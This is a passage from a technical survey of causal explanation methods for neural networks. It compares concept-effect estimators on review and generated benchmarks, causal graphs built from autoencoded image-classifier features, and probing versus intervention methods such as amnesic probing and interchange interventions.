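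INLP and CausaLM try to remove an aspect from the network's internal representation of the text. INLP repeatedly trains a linear classifier to detect the aspect and deletes the direction the classifier used. CausaLM trains a new version of the language model to make the aspect hard to detect. It also tries to preserve the aspect most correlated with the removed one, because that aspect might otherwise be a confounder. Both methods then compare the network's outputs before and after the removal.

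These were the errors for BERT, averaged over five training runs:

| Method | Euclidean distance | Cosine distance | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate counterfactual | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| S-Learner | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| INLP | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| ConExp | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| CausaLM | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| TCAV | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| ConceptSHAP | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
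| Random guess | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

TCAV, ConceptSHAP, CausaLM and ConExp all did worse than the baseline on every measure. INLP matched the baseline on direction but was worse than random guessing on size. The tests also covered RoBERTa, GPT-2 and an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network. INLP again did well on direction for RoBERTa, but not for GPT-2, where its cosine distance was 1.00. S-Learner was the only strong alternative to the baseline, with the lowest Euclidean distance of any method on BERT and the other three networks. But when the networks only had to tell positive reviews from negative ones, the baseline's Euclidean distance was 0.18 to 0.20, compared with at least 0.28 for every other method.

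The baseline's results for star ratings are less impressive than its rank suggests. On the LSTM, CausaLM had a Euclidean distance of 0.76, a norm difference of 0.76 and a cosine distance of 1.00, as would be expected if it predicted almost no effect. The baseline's Euclidean distance was 0.86, so always answering "no effect" would probably have scored better. A different review with the right labels still differs from the original in wording, length and enthusiasm, which adds noise to the baseline's prediction.

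The comparison also put some established methods at a disadvantage. TCAV's direction for food was trained to separate reviews that express an opinion about the food, good or bad, from reviews that don't, and TCAV gives the same output whether the food gets better or worse. INLP and CausaLM can estimate only the effect of removing an aspect, but they were also scored on changes between positive and negative. The poor scores are therefore good evidence against using these methods, as adapted here, to predict such changes, but weaker evidence against their original uses.

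### Edits by language models and better matches

In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (2023), Gat, Calderon and colleagues replaced the human editor with a language model. They asked ChatGPT to change one aspect of a review and keep the confounding aspects fixed, then ran the network on the edited review. They also trained T5, a much smaller model, on pairs of original and human-edited reviews so that it could write the edits.

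Writing an edit for every explanation is slow and expensive, so Gat and colleagues also improved the matching of real reviews. They trained an encoder, a network that turns each review into a list of numbers, so that the best substitutes for a review end up closest to it. From closest to furthest, the intended order is:

1. correct edits of the same review
2. other reviews with the right aspect labels
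3. edits that changed the wrong aspect
4. other reviews with the wrong labels

For each pair of these groups, training minimises

loss = -log [Σ₊ exp(s/τ) / (Σ₊ exp(s/τ) + Σ₋ exp(s/τ))]

where s is a text's cosine similarity to the original review, Σ₊ runs over texts from the group that should be closer, Σ₋ runs over texts from the other group, and τ is a constant. ChatGPT writes the edits for training, but once the encoder is ready, finding a match is up to 1,000 times faster than generating an edit.

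Gat and colleagues tested these methods on the human edits from *CEBaB*. They explained the predictions of three small networks, including BERT, and two versions of Llama 2, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The errors below are averaged over all five models and three distances. The last column gives the errors when a method averages the outputs for ten substitutes instead of using one.

| Source of the substitute text | One substitute | Ten substitutes |
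|---|---|---|
| T5, trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT, shown three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Match from the new encoder | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Review with the same predicted labels (the earlier baseline) | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Match from an encoder trained to predict stars | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Random review with the new value of the changed aspect | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Written edits were far better than matches for every model, including Llama 2. Averaging helped every method, and ten random reviews beat one review with carefully matched labels, which suggests that much of the baseline's error was noise. The new encoder's main limitation was the small pool of about 730 reviews. When Gat and colleagues added the human edits to the pool, the encoder's error fell to 0.09 because it could usually find the right edit.

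They also argue that a good explanation must at least be "order-faithful", meaning that it ranks one change above another only if the first has the larger causal effect. They prove that approximate counterfactuals meet this condition. For any method that uses only observed data, however, they prove that a hidden confounder can reverse the true order without changing the explanation. The proof for approximate counterfactuals shows that their expected output equals the output under the intervention. This holds only if the edits or matches are right on average, so the theorem doesn't guarantee order-faithfulness for the edits ChatGPT actually writes.

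To check their results on another task, Gat and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite tweets as if the writer had a different age, gender or job. ChatGPT's edits again beat matching. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison may favour ChatGPT's edits, because a similar language model wrote the reference texts here.

### A benchmark built from equations

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, avoid human editors by generating the original texts from an SCM. The texts are interviews with nurses, medical forum posts and personal statements from job applicants. The models being explained predict, respectively, whether a nurse experiences violence at work, which disease a patient has, and how good an applicant is.

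In the nurse data, for example, age affects years of experience. There are three age groups, numbered 0 to 2, and three levels of experience:

experience = 0.8 × age group + noise, rounded and kept between 0 and 2

Suppose a nurse in the youngest group, aged 24 to 32, has a noise term of 0.3. The sum is 0.3, which rounds to 0, meaning 4 to 9 years of experience. We can keep the noise term and set the age group to 2 to see what would happen if the nurse were 46 to 55. The sum is then 1.9, which rounds to 2, meaning 20 to 25 years. Other equations update the nurse's licence and seniority.

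GPT-4o turns each set of values into a text, using a template and a few personal details to make the texts less uniform. To write the counterfactual, it gets the same template and details with the updated values. Toker and colleagues turn off random word choice so that chance differences in wording don't add to the measured effect. The counterfactual text describes an invented world, but it is a counterfactual in Pearl's sense because every background term is held fixed.

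They explained five models: DeBERTa, T5 and a small Qwen model, which they trained on the tasks, and Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, which they simply prompted. Another language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, wrote the edits for the method that relies on them. In this table, the error again averages the three distances, and the order score is the share of comparisons between two changes that a method gets right:

| Method | Error, all models | Order, all models | Error, GPT-4o | Order, GPT-4o |
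|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits by Gemini | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Match on predicted labels | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Match on general similarity | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Match from an encoder trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.70 |

Matching now beat written edits, reversing the ranking from the restaurant reviews. An exception is GPT-4o on the job applications, where Gemini's edits had an error of 0.43 and the best matching method had 0.50. The ranking among matching methods also changed. An encoder trained to predict the label worked best here, but on restaurant reviews it had been no better than random when each method used one match. One would expect such an encoder to do badly, because it tends to place texts with the same label together, and a match with the original's label hides the effect of the change. Toker and colleagues suggest that training on the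 task produces more meaningful matches, but that doesn't explain why the encoder did poorly on restaurant reviews.

The encoder's advantage also depended on which model was being explained. The encoder was a version of DeBERTa, and its error was only 0.16 when the explained model was DeBERTa. For Llama 3.1, an encoder without task training did slightly better on the interviews and the job applications. The results for DeBERTa may therefore be weak evidence about models not trained on the task, including models newer than GPT-4o.

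Methods that work on hidden layers still did poorly. LEACE, a more recent way of removing a concept, had an error of 0.65 on the medical posts, compared with 0.36 for the best matching method. ConceptSHAP, using directions from TCAV, ranked the concepts by overall importance, but on the same posts it ordered only a third of concept pairs correctly, while random ordering would get about half right.

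Toker and colleagues think language models did well on restaurant reviews because they edit text much as people do, and that the test therefore measured how well they imitate human editors. This claim is too strong, because the test compares effects on the network's output, not wording, and changing the food while leaving the service alone is a proper intervention whoever makes it. Gemini may have done worse in the invented world because it had to guess the consequences of each change. It was told which concepts depend on a nurse's age, but not how strongly. This cannot be the whole explanation, because matching on predicted labels beat Gemini even though it holds the other concepts fixed.

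A different prompt would not have made the written edits as accurate as matching. Toker and colleagues chose a prompt that distinguishes confounders from concepts that the change may affect, and call it the best of the four they tried. But in their results on job applications, a prompt that lists all the concepts had a lower error, 0.54 compared with 0.57. Both errors are far above that of the best matching method, which averages about 0.28 for the same models.

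Measured effects are also useful without any explanation method. Toker and colleagues changed one fact about a job applicant at a time and added up the absolute changes in GPT-4o's output probabilities. The total was 0.21 for gender and 0.42 for race, compared with 0.68 for education and 0.73 for work experience. They suspect that training after the initial language modelling made GPT-4o less sensitive to demographic facts. However, a nurse's race had an effect of 0.72 on GPT-4o's predictions of violence, twice its effect on DeBERTa's predictions.

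### What an edit changes besides the aspect

A measured effect is exact for the two texts that went into the network, but the texts may differ in more than the intended aspect. *CEBaB* prints eight randomly drawn edit pairs, and at least two have this problem. In one pair, both texts are edits of the same review. The first was meant to express a negative opinion of the ambiance and reads "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" The second was meant to express no opinion of the ambiance, but it reads the same except for "loved" in place of "hated". Readers gave the first one star and the second five. In another pair, a worker who had to make the review negative about noise replaced "a HOTEL restaurant" with "an extremely loud restaurant", which also removed the fact that it was in a hotel. A method that correctly predicted the effect of ambiance or noise alone would be penalized on these pairs.

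In 176 cases, the dataset contains two edits of the same review with the same goal. The two edits' ratings usually differ by at most one star, which the researchers do not consider a major problem. But one star is slightly more than the average effect of changing ambiance from negative to positive. Averaging over many reviews largely cancels this noise, but the main error score uses individual effects, so the noise remains.

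Generating both texts from equations gives more control, but not complete control. Human annotators could find or infer all the intended facts in the medical posts but only 84.7 per cent of those in the job applications. If a text never mentions an applicant's volunteering, changing that fact in the equations may not affect a model that would respond to it if the text mentioned it.

Food, service, ambiance and noise also cover only a small part of what a network might use. If a network gave higher ratings to longer reviews, edits to these four aspects would not be designed to reveal it. The generated datasets have at least eight concepts each, including some that affect others, but these were also chosen in advance.

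Even perfect predictions of these effects would not reveal how a network computes its output, because two networks with different hidden layers can give the same probabilities for every text and therefore have the same effects. Matching and written edits only require running the network, so they are easy to apply to a model such as GPT-4o, but they cannot identify which part of a network to repair. TCAV and INLP examine hidden layers. They may describe those layers correctly despite their low scores, because a direction can carry information about food even if the network doesn't use it to choose a rating.

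## A causal Bayesian network over a network's hidden features

In *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*, Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018) built a causal Bayesian network from a neural network's internal features, the quantities it computes in its hidden layers. They wanted to find the parts of the neural network that matter to a prediction. They worked with image classifiers, including one that classifies photographs by whether they contain a pedestrian.

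### Why not use the neurons?

Harradon and colleagues point out that a network's own wiring and weights are already a correct causal model. But knowing that a particular neuron caused the network to detect a pedestrian is not a useful explanation, and a user who can change only single neurons cannot test how the presence of a head affects the detection.

Neurons are also not inherently the right variables. Suppose someone inserts two layers into a network, one that multiplies the activations by a matrix and a second that multiplies the result by the matrix's inverse. Every output stays the same, but the neurons between the two layers hold mixtures of the old activations, such as a + b and a - b in place of a and b.

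Harradon and colleagues therefore wanted to replace the neurons with a smaller set of concepts, such as heads and legs. Ideally, the replacement would preserve the joint distribution of inputs and outputs and the effect of any intervention on the input. Neither condition covers interventions on the concepts, so a model could meet both and still be wrong about what happens when someone removes "head" from the hidden layers. The theory of causal abstraction also requires that intervening on the neurons and translating the result into concepts give the same distribution as making the matching intervention on the concepts (Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar, 2026, *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*).

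### Compressing the hidden layers

To find concepts, the researchers trained three or four autoencoders for each classifier, spaced evenly through its convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns. Each autoencoder compresses a layer's activations into a code and rebuilds the activations from it. The code is a stack of feature images, each showing where one feature appears in the photograph.

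Let a be the activations, c the encoder, d the decoder and r the rest of the network. Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

- **The shallow loss**, Σ|d(c(a)) - a|, measures how far the rebuilt activations are from the originals.
- **The deep loss**, KL(r(a) ‖ r(d(c(a)))), measures how much the classifier's output probabilities change when it receives the rebuilt activations.
- **The interpretability loss** favours feature images that are mostly zero, spatially smooth and independent of one another.

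The deep loss gets much more weight than the shallow one, so the decoder may alter the activations slightly as long as the classification stays the same, which leaves more freedom to find readable codes. The researchers trained the shallowest autoencoder first, inserted it into the network, and then trained the next. They adjusted the loss weights by factors of ten until the results "seemed reasonable".

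The resulting causal model describes the network with the autoencoders inserted. Training keeps this modified network's outputs close to the original's on ordinary images, but doesn't constrain them after someone edits an autoencoder's code.

### Fitting the graph

The researchers then built the causal Bayesian network as follows:

1. Run training images through the network, setting each whole feature image to zero with probability 0.1, independently of the others. Record the values in all later layers.
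2. Drop the features that hardly vary. Many are always zero.
3. Replace each remaining feature image with its average, and sort the averages into two bins, low and high.
4. Draw arrows from every feature in one layer to every feature in the next, and from the last layer to the output. The shallowest features depend on the image's label.
5. Estimate the probability of each value given the values of its parents.

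Heads and legs usually appear together, and random zeroing can separate their effects. But the third step puts a zeroed feature in the same bin as one that was naturally low. If a feature is naturally high in 40 per cent of images, zeroing it in a tenth of those moves 4 per cent of images from high to low. Only 4 of every 64 low cases then come from the experiment, and the rest are ordinary observations. The model can adjust for the other features in the layer, but only through their binned averages, which do not show whether a head was above the legs or beside them.

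Harradon and colleagues found that two bins were enough to maximise the probability of the data under their model. But even with two bins, a probability table can become too large if a feature has many parents. In *Explaining Deep Learning Models using Causal Inference*, Narendra, Sankaran and colleagues (2018) built a similar model from a network's raw filters, also zeroing 10 per cent at random. One filter in VGG19, a common image classifier, can have 256 parents. If each has two values, the filter's probability table would need 2²⁵⁶ entries, or about 10⁷⁷, so they fitted regressions instead. Harradon and colleagues' published ranking lists only 14 features, with at most four at any level, and a table for four two-valued parents needs only 16 rows.

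Narendra and colleagues then checked their fitted equations by using them in place of the network to classify images:

| Network | Accuracy of the network | Accuracy of the fitted equations |
|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 0.910 | 0.902 |
| ResNet32 | 0.924 | 0.727 |
| LeNet5 | 0.706 | 0.830 |

These equations used the overall strength of each filter's response. When the researchers reduced each filter to two values, the equations together did worse than random guessing, although individual equations averaged about 98 per cent accuracy. They chose the two values differently from Harradon and colleagues, so the result may not carry over, but it shows that a good fit at each step doesn't guarantee a good model of the whole network. For LeNet5, the equations were more accurate than the network they were meant to describe, so they must have disagreed with it on at least 12 per cent of images. Agreement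 with the network would have been a better test than accuracy, but Harradon and colleagues report neither measure.

### The expected causal effect

To rank the features, Harradon and colleagues first define the effect of a value xᵢ on an output y, given some evidence Z:

Effect(xᵢ → y, Z) = P(y | do(xᵢ), Z′) - P(y | Z′)

Here Z′ is the part of the evidence that the feature cannot affect. The expected causal effect averages this over the values the feature may have had, given all the evidence:

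Expected effect = Σ P(xᵢ | Z) × Effect(xᵢ → y, Z), over all values xᵢ

Consider an invented feature for a person's outline, with no confounders. Without any intervention, the network outputs "person" for 48 per cent of photographs.

| Outline | Share of all photographs | Chance of "person" after setting this value | Effect | Share of photographs labelled "person" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.90 - 0.48 = 0.42 | 0.75 |
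| Low | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 - 0.48 = -0.28 | 0.25 |

If the network has output "person", the expected effect of the outline on that output is 0.75 × 0.42 - 0.25 × 0.28 = 0.245.

Comparing two interventions, as the causal concept effect does, gives 0.90 - 0.20 = 0.70 here. Harradon and colleagues instead compare an intervention with no intervention because they want to explain an output that has already occurred. Their measure shows how much the feature's probable value raised the chance of that output above its usual level.

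The evidence about the output is essential. Without it, the weights are 0.40 and 0.60, and the expected effect is 0.40 × 0.42 - 0.60 × 0.28 = 0. The expected effect would also be zero for any other unconfounded feature, however important.

Comparing with no intervention also has a cost. For a feature like this one, which is high with probability q and changes the chance of the output by d, the expected effect works out as

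q(1 - q)d² / P(y)

If the outline were high in 99 per cent of photographs, its score would fall to about 0.005, even though removing it would still lower the chance of "person" by 0.70. Because d is squared, a feature that makes the network *less* likely to output "person" also gets a positive score.

### Pedestrians and birds

Harradon and colleagues applied the method to VGG19 trained on photographs of birds, and to VGG16 and a small six-layer network trained on the Inria pedestrian photographs. They published effects only for VGG16. These were the highest scores at each level, with level 0 nearest the input:

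| Level | Feature | Expected causal effect |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Unnamed | 0.175 |
| 3 | A person's outline | 0.097 |
| 2 | Unnamed | 0.057 |
| 1 | Unnamed | 0.028 |
| 0 | Unnamed | 0.017 |

A feature for feet, also at level 3, scored only 0.0007. Harradon and colleagues suggest that visible feet may not matter much to the classification. That is possible, but a feature whose value nearly always falls in the same bin would also get a low score. In one photograph, the outline had an effect of 0.13, the largest of any feature there.

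The scores shrink at every step towards the input. This may be because individual features in early layers matter less, but the causal model also passes on only one binary value per feature at each level, which could weaken the effects of features far from the output. Comparing the outline with the feet is therefore safer than comparing it with a feature at level 0.

The top feature has no picture or name, so a reader learns that something at level 4 matters but not what it is. For the birds, the researchers show one feature that seems to respond to heads and another to body colour, but they don't give the effects of either.

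They did not test the method on a network whose important features were known or compare it with any other explanation method. They also did not check the graph's predictions against the effects of zeroing features in images not used for fitting, though their setup would have made this easy.

The features' names are also uncertain, because they rest on evidence of association. To name a feature, the researchers found the photographs with the most similar feature images and looked for what the photographs had in common. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, found that the parts of an image where a feature is most active often accompany its activation without causing it. One feature that looked like a detector of open mouths also needed eyes and a nose to activate.

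A feature can even point in nearly the same direction as a real concept and still stay inactive when that concept is present. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained sparse autoencoders, whose codes have only a few nonzero values at a time, on artificial data with known features. Of the learned features that pointed in almost exactly the same direction as a true one, 9 per cent in a well-trained autoencoder and up to 77 per cent in a poor one never became active when the true feature was present.

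### Does zeroing a code avoid impossible states?

Changing a few activations directly can put a hidden layer in an off-distribution state, one that no image could produce. Harradon and colleagues expected that editing codes instead would avoid this problem, because the autoencoder learns how activations vary together and so activations rebuilt from an edited code should still look normal.

This is only partly convincing. Suppose the codes for outline and legs are always both active or both zero. Setting only one to zero creates a combination that never occurred in the decoder's training, and nothing ensures that the decoder will turn it into realistic activations. One of the training losses encourages the codes to be independent, which would make every combination normal, but outline and legs come from the same person, so their codes can hardly be independent. Zeroing several features at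 once adds to the problem. With 14 features, each zeroed with probability 0.1, about 42 per cent of runs have at least two zeroed.

Zero is a common value in a sparse code, so zeroing is safer than substituting an arbitrary number. Harradon and colleagues don't report a direct test, which would compare the rebuilt activations with those from real images. They limited themselves to zeroing because their codes still contained spatial detail, and they planned to try autoencoders that compress it away.

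### Masked images and cut connections

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2019) reused the losses and the expected causal effect in *When Causal Intervention Meets Adversarial Examples and Image Masking*. They repeated the bird experiment and found an effect of 0.0076 for one feature. They considered this enough to validate their method, although Harradon and colleagues had published no number to compare it with.

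Yang and colleagues also measured effects on altered images. For one feature of a chest X-ray classifier, the expected effect was 0.0138 on unaltered images. It fell to about -0.00001 when they masked a random 10 per cent of each image, and to a similar value when they added adversarial noise, small changes designed to mislead the network. They call the measure robust, which is hard to reconcile with a thousandfold drop. They also propose using its sensitivity to detect adversarial images, but harmless masking produced much the same drop as an attack.

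Ahmad, Béreux and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks*, did without autoencoders and a fitted graph. They intervened on the connections of the original network:

1. Choose a class, and cut each last-layer neuron's connection to that class's output, one neuron at a time.
2. Record how the output changes over many images of the class, and use a t-test at the 5 per cent level to decide whether the average change differs from zero.
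3. Call a neuron critical if cutting its connection significantly lowers the output, and harmful if it raises the output.
4. Move back one layer and repeat, cutting only the connections to the critical neurons already found.

Working backwards avoids testing every connection in a large network. In 1,000 runs, the researchers weakened connections by varying amounts instead of cutting them, and 98 to 100 per cent of the neurons they found appeared every time. Weakening a connection disturbs a network less than cutting it, so this is some evidence that the results don't depend on extreme interventions.

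The t-tests are less reassuring. Testing 512 neurons at the 5 per cent level would flag about 26 as significant even if none had an average effect, and Ahmad and colleagues don't describe a correction for this. With enough images, even a tiny effect can also be statistically significant.

The researchers did test the neurons' importance on separate images. Masking less than 20 per cent of the critical neurons sharply reduced the accuracy of four ImageNet classifiers on the chosen classes. Half of the critical neurons made up at most 3.8 per cent of a network on average. This result would be more convincing if the researchers had also masked the same number of random neurons for comparison. Heatmaps based on the critical neurons changed less than those of other methods when noise was added to the images. On ImageNet, though, these heatmaps were only about as good as the others at finding the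 regions that affected the output.

Ahmad and colleagues intend the method for experts who debug networks. They give up the concepts that other people can understand, which Harradon and colleagues wanted, so that they can take measurements on the actual network.

In a later paper, *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) describe causal models of game-playing programs. These models use readable variables, such as the number and position of enemies, instead of hidden activations, which the paper leaves for future work. The researchers tested explanations on people who played a StarCraft II minigame alongside a program. They had deliberately made the program fail in certain situations, for instance when an enemy was in the bottom left quadrant and the player had an odd number of marines, so they knew the causes of failure. After seeing the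 explanations, participants understood the program better and scored higher, and some lured enemies away from places where the program would fail.

### Newer graphs of learned features

Recent work on image classifiers also finds concepts at several layers and connects them. Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, find several circuits for one image, each tied to a specific visual concept. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) links concepts across seven parts of the classifier ResNet50. It compares three ways of extracting concepts and reports that a simple clustering method reconstructed the activations more accurately than sparse autoencoders in most layers.

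Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026), in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, use a method closer to that of Harradon and colleagues. They trained sparse autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 Medium, a small language model, and fitted a directed acyclic graph to the 64 most frequently active features. To evaluate the graph, they set features with many outgoing arrows to zero and compared the effects with those of zeroing random features. This comparison gave a score of 5.65, against 1.03 when both groups were random.

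However, they calculated these effects from the fitted linear equations without running GPT-2, so features with many arrows in the graph naturally have larger calculated effects. A more basic problem is that all 64 features come from the same layer. GPT-2 computes that layer from the one before, so features within it cannot cause one another, and the arrows can only reflect associations. Harradon and colleagues avoided this mistake by drawing arrows only from one layer to the next.

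Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025) ask when learned features are the right ones, which is the problem the inverse matrices raised. Their paper, *Beyond the Black Box*, is about diffusion models, which turn noise into a picture step by step. They treat features from the noisiest steps as abstract concepts and features from later steps as details. The arrows run from details to concepts, so wheels, a frame and handlebars in the right arrangement make a bicycle. They prove that under certain conditions, including a sufficiently sparse graph, each learned feature corresponds to exactly one true concept rather than a mixture like a + b. But the true concepts in this proof belong to the process that produced the pictures, so the theorem does not establish which features a network uses.

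Saulus and colleagues learn the concepts and the graph connecting them at the same time. They assume that many low-level variables, such as neurons, affect one another only through a few hidden factors. To identify a factor, they require at least one variable that influences only that factor and at least one that is influenced only by it. These variables don't have to be known in advance. They prove that the factors then form a causal abstraction, which supplies the condition on concept interventions that Harradon and colleagues' account lacks. They tested the method on simulations with known answers, but for a real network trained on arithmetic they could judge the learned factors only qualitatively.

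## Language models: information that can be read out and information that is used

Finding a feature in a hidden layer does not show that the network uses it. To test whether it does, researchers who study language models often change the activations and measure the effect on the output.

### What a probe can find

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from a network's activations. For example, a probe might be given the numbers that BERT computes for the word "ran" and trained to predict that the word is a verb. Training the probe does not change BERT. If the probe does much better than guessing on new sentences, the activations contain information about the property.

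A probe's accuracy measures an association between activations and labels, which can exist even if the network never uses the labelled property. For example, suppose the network that outputs x₁ and ignores x₂ has two hidden neurons that copy the inputs, h₁ = x₁ and h₂ = x₂. A probe can read x₂ from this layer with perfect accuracy, although the network outputs h₁ and never uses h₂. If we delete h₂, a probe can still predict x₂ from h₁ with 90 per cent accuracy, because the inputs agree in 90 per cent of cases.

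A probe can also do well by learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang found in 2019 that probes often do well even on labels with no linguistic meaning, because individual words are easy to recognise from the activations.

### Removing what the probe found

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, test whether BERT uses a property by removing it and measuring how much worse BERT gets at predicting words. They remove it with INLP, the method used on the restaurant reviews, which repeatedly trains a linear classifier to predict the property and deletes the directions the classifier relied on. Deleting a direction w of length 1 replaces the activations h with h - (w·h)w, which has no component along w. They do this in BERT's last layer until a new classifier is at most one percentage point more accurate than always guessing the most common label, then measure how well BERT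 predicts words from the remaining activations.

Deleting directions can do damage whatever information they contain, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted the same number of random directions. Before any deletion, BERT predicted 94 per cent of the words correctly. (This is high because BERT could see the word it had to predict.) All the figures below are percentages:

| Property | Most common label | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without random directions |
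|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 11.4 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 13.2 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 31.8 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 86.1 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe was 83 per cent accurate at predicting whether a word ended a phrase, yet removing this information did not harm BERT's performance. The probe for named entities was only 7 points better than guessing, but removing that information lowered BERT's performance by 11 points. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from removal was close to zero, though six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

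The result for the 12 parts of speech is the most convincing. Removing this information did far more damage than removing random directions. When the researchers also hid the word and BERT had to guess it from context, its accuracy fell from 57.0 per cent to 33.3 per cent, compared with 54.6 per cent when random directions were removed. The mistakes also fit the explanation. In the sentences the researchers inspected, BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final". Across 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, BERT predicted a noun or verb for 200 before the removal and 3,982 afterwards.

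The evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations is weak. INLP deleted 738 directions from activations with 768 dimensions, and deleting random directions instead was nearly as harmful. With the word hidden, accuracy was 4.67 per cent after either deletion. By Elazar and colleagues' own rule, that is no evidence that BERT uses the property, but they still list it among the important properties.

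Another worry is that INLP removes whatever helps to predict the label, including properties that merely correlate with it, such as a word's position in the sentence. The researchers therefore gave the true labels back to BERT as extra numbers and retrained its last step. For the 12 parts of speech, accuracy rose to 97.3 per cent. This result is reassuring but not decisive, because a retrained network may use the labels to make up for other information it lost.

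A removal that doesn't change the output is also hard to interpret. INLP removes only what a linear classifier can find, so the information may survive in another form. Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues point out in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) that an unchanged output shows only that the final layer did not use the property. An earlier layer may have used it. BERT's earlier layers may use phrase boundaries, for example, since removing them from the middle layers did reduce its accuracy at guessing hidden words. Removing part-of-speech information with the word hidden did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12, whereas probes could read that information accurately only towards the last layers. The layer where a property is easiest to read is therefore a poor guide to where the network depends on it.

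Jacovi and colleagues also ask which alternative a property helps to rule out. They compare the probability p of the predicted label P with that of one alternative Q, before and after an intervention that changes p to q:

effect = p(P) / [p(P) + p(Q)] - q(P) / [q(P) + q(Q)]

They applied this to RoBERTa on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Networks often predict "follows" when every content word of the second sentence also appears in the first. Removing this overlap had an effect of 0.433 when "neither" was the alternative but only 0.006 when "contradicts" was. So RoBERTa used the overlap to rule out "neither", which the probability of "follows" alone could not have shown.

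### Copying a value from one run into another

Removing a property can show that a network needs it, but not how the network uses it. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) test a more specific hypothesis in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*. They write down an algorithm and check whether part of the network behaves like one of the algorithm's steps.

Their introductory example is a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The proposed algorithm is a small SCM that first computes S = x + y and then outputs S + z. The hypothesis is that some group of neurons, L, holds S. An interchange intervention tests this as follows:

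1. Run the network on (1, 2, 3). It outputs 6.
2. Run it on (4, 5, 6) and record the activations at L.
3. Run it on (1, 2, 3) again, but replace the activations at L with the recorded ones.
4. Make the same change in the algorithm. S is now 4 + 5 = 9 and z is still 3, so the output should be 12.
5. Check whether the network also outputs 12.

An output of 12 does not yet confirm the hypothesis. Each number in the second input is 3 larger than in the first, so the network would also output 12 if L held y + z or x + z. A second input of (2, 4, 7) separates all the possibilities:

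| Sum held at L | Output with (4, 5, 6) | Output with (2, 4, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that the network uses | 6 | 6 |
| x | 9 | 7 |
| y | 9 | 8 |
| x + y | 12 | 9 |
| z | 9 | 10 |
| x + z | 12 | 11 |
| y + z | 12 | 12 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 13 |

Geiger and colleagues require the network and the algorithm to agree for every pair of inputs. With numbers from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 inputs and therefore a million ordered pairs.

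This test gives more information than an attribution score. A score for L would measure how much L contributed to the output, but not whether L held x + y or only x. The test is also unaffected by information that the network does not use. If the activations at L also varied with z, a probe might find z there, but copying L would not carry z into the output.

### When an algorithm describes a network

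If every intervention on the algorithm has a matching intervention on the network with the same result, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, give the general theory. Each variable in the algorithm gets its own group of neurons, and some neurons may be left over. A map τ translates the state of the neurons into values of the algorithm's variables, and a map ω translates interventions on the neurons into interventions on those variables. The algorithm is an abstraction if, for every intervention i that ω can translate,

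τ(state of the network after i) = state of the algorithm after ω(i)

This is the condition from the previous section: intervening and then translating must give the same result as translating and then intervening.

A network can spread one variable over neurons that also hold another, so assigning each variable its own group of neurons does not always work. Suppose two neurons hold a + b and a - b. In the first run a is 1 and b is 2, so the neurons hold 3 and -1. In the second run a is 5 and b is 7, so they hold 12 and -2. Copying only the first neuron's value from the second run into the first gives 12 and -1, which corresponds to a = 5.5 and b = 6.5. To copy a alone, one has to convert the first run's values to a and b, change a to 5, and convert back, which gives 7 and 3. The 2023 theory covers such interventions, and a method called distributed alignment search learns the conversion from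 data.

Real networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), researchers aim for approximate abstraction. A common measure is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interventions after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts.

### A test on sentence pairs

Geiger and colleagues tried the method on artificial sentence pairs full of words such as "every", "no" and "not". For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". An algorithm labelled the pairs correctly by comparing matching phrases and combining the results step by step up a tree. On new pairs, BERT was 88.5 per cent accurate and an LSTM 46.3 per cent, although both had exceeded 99 per cent on the training data.

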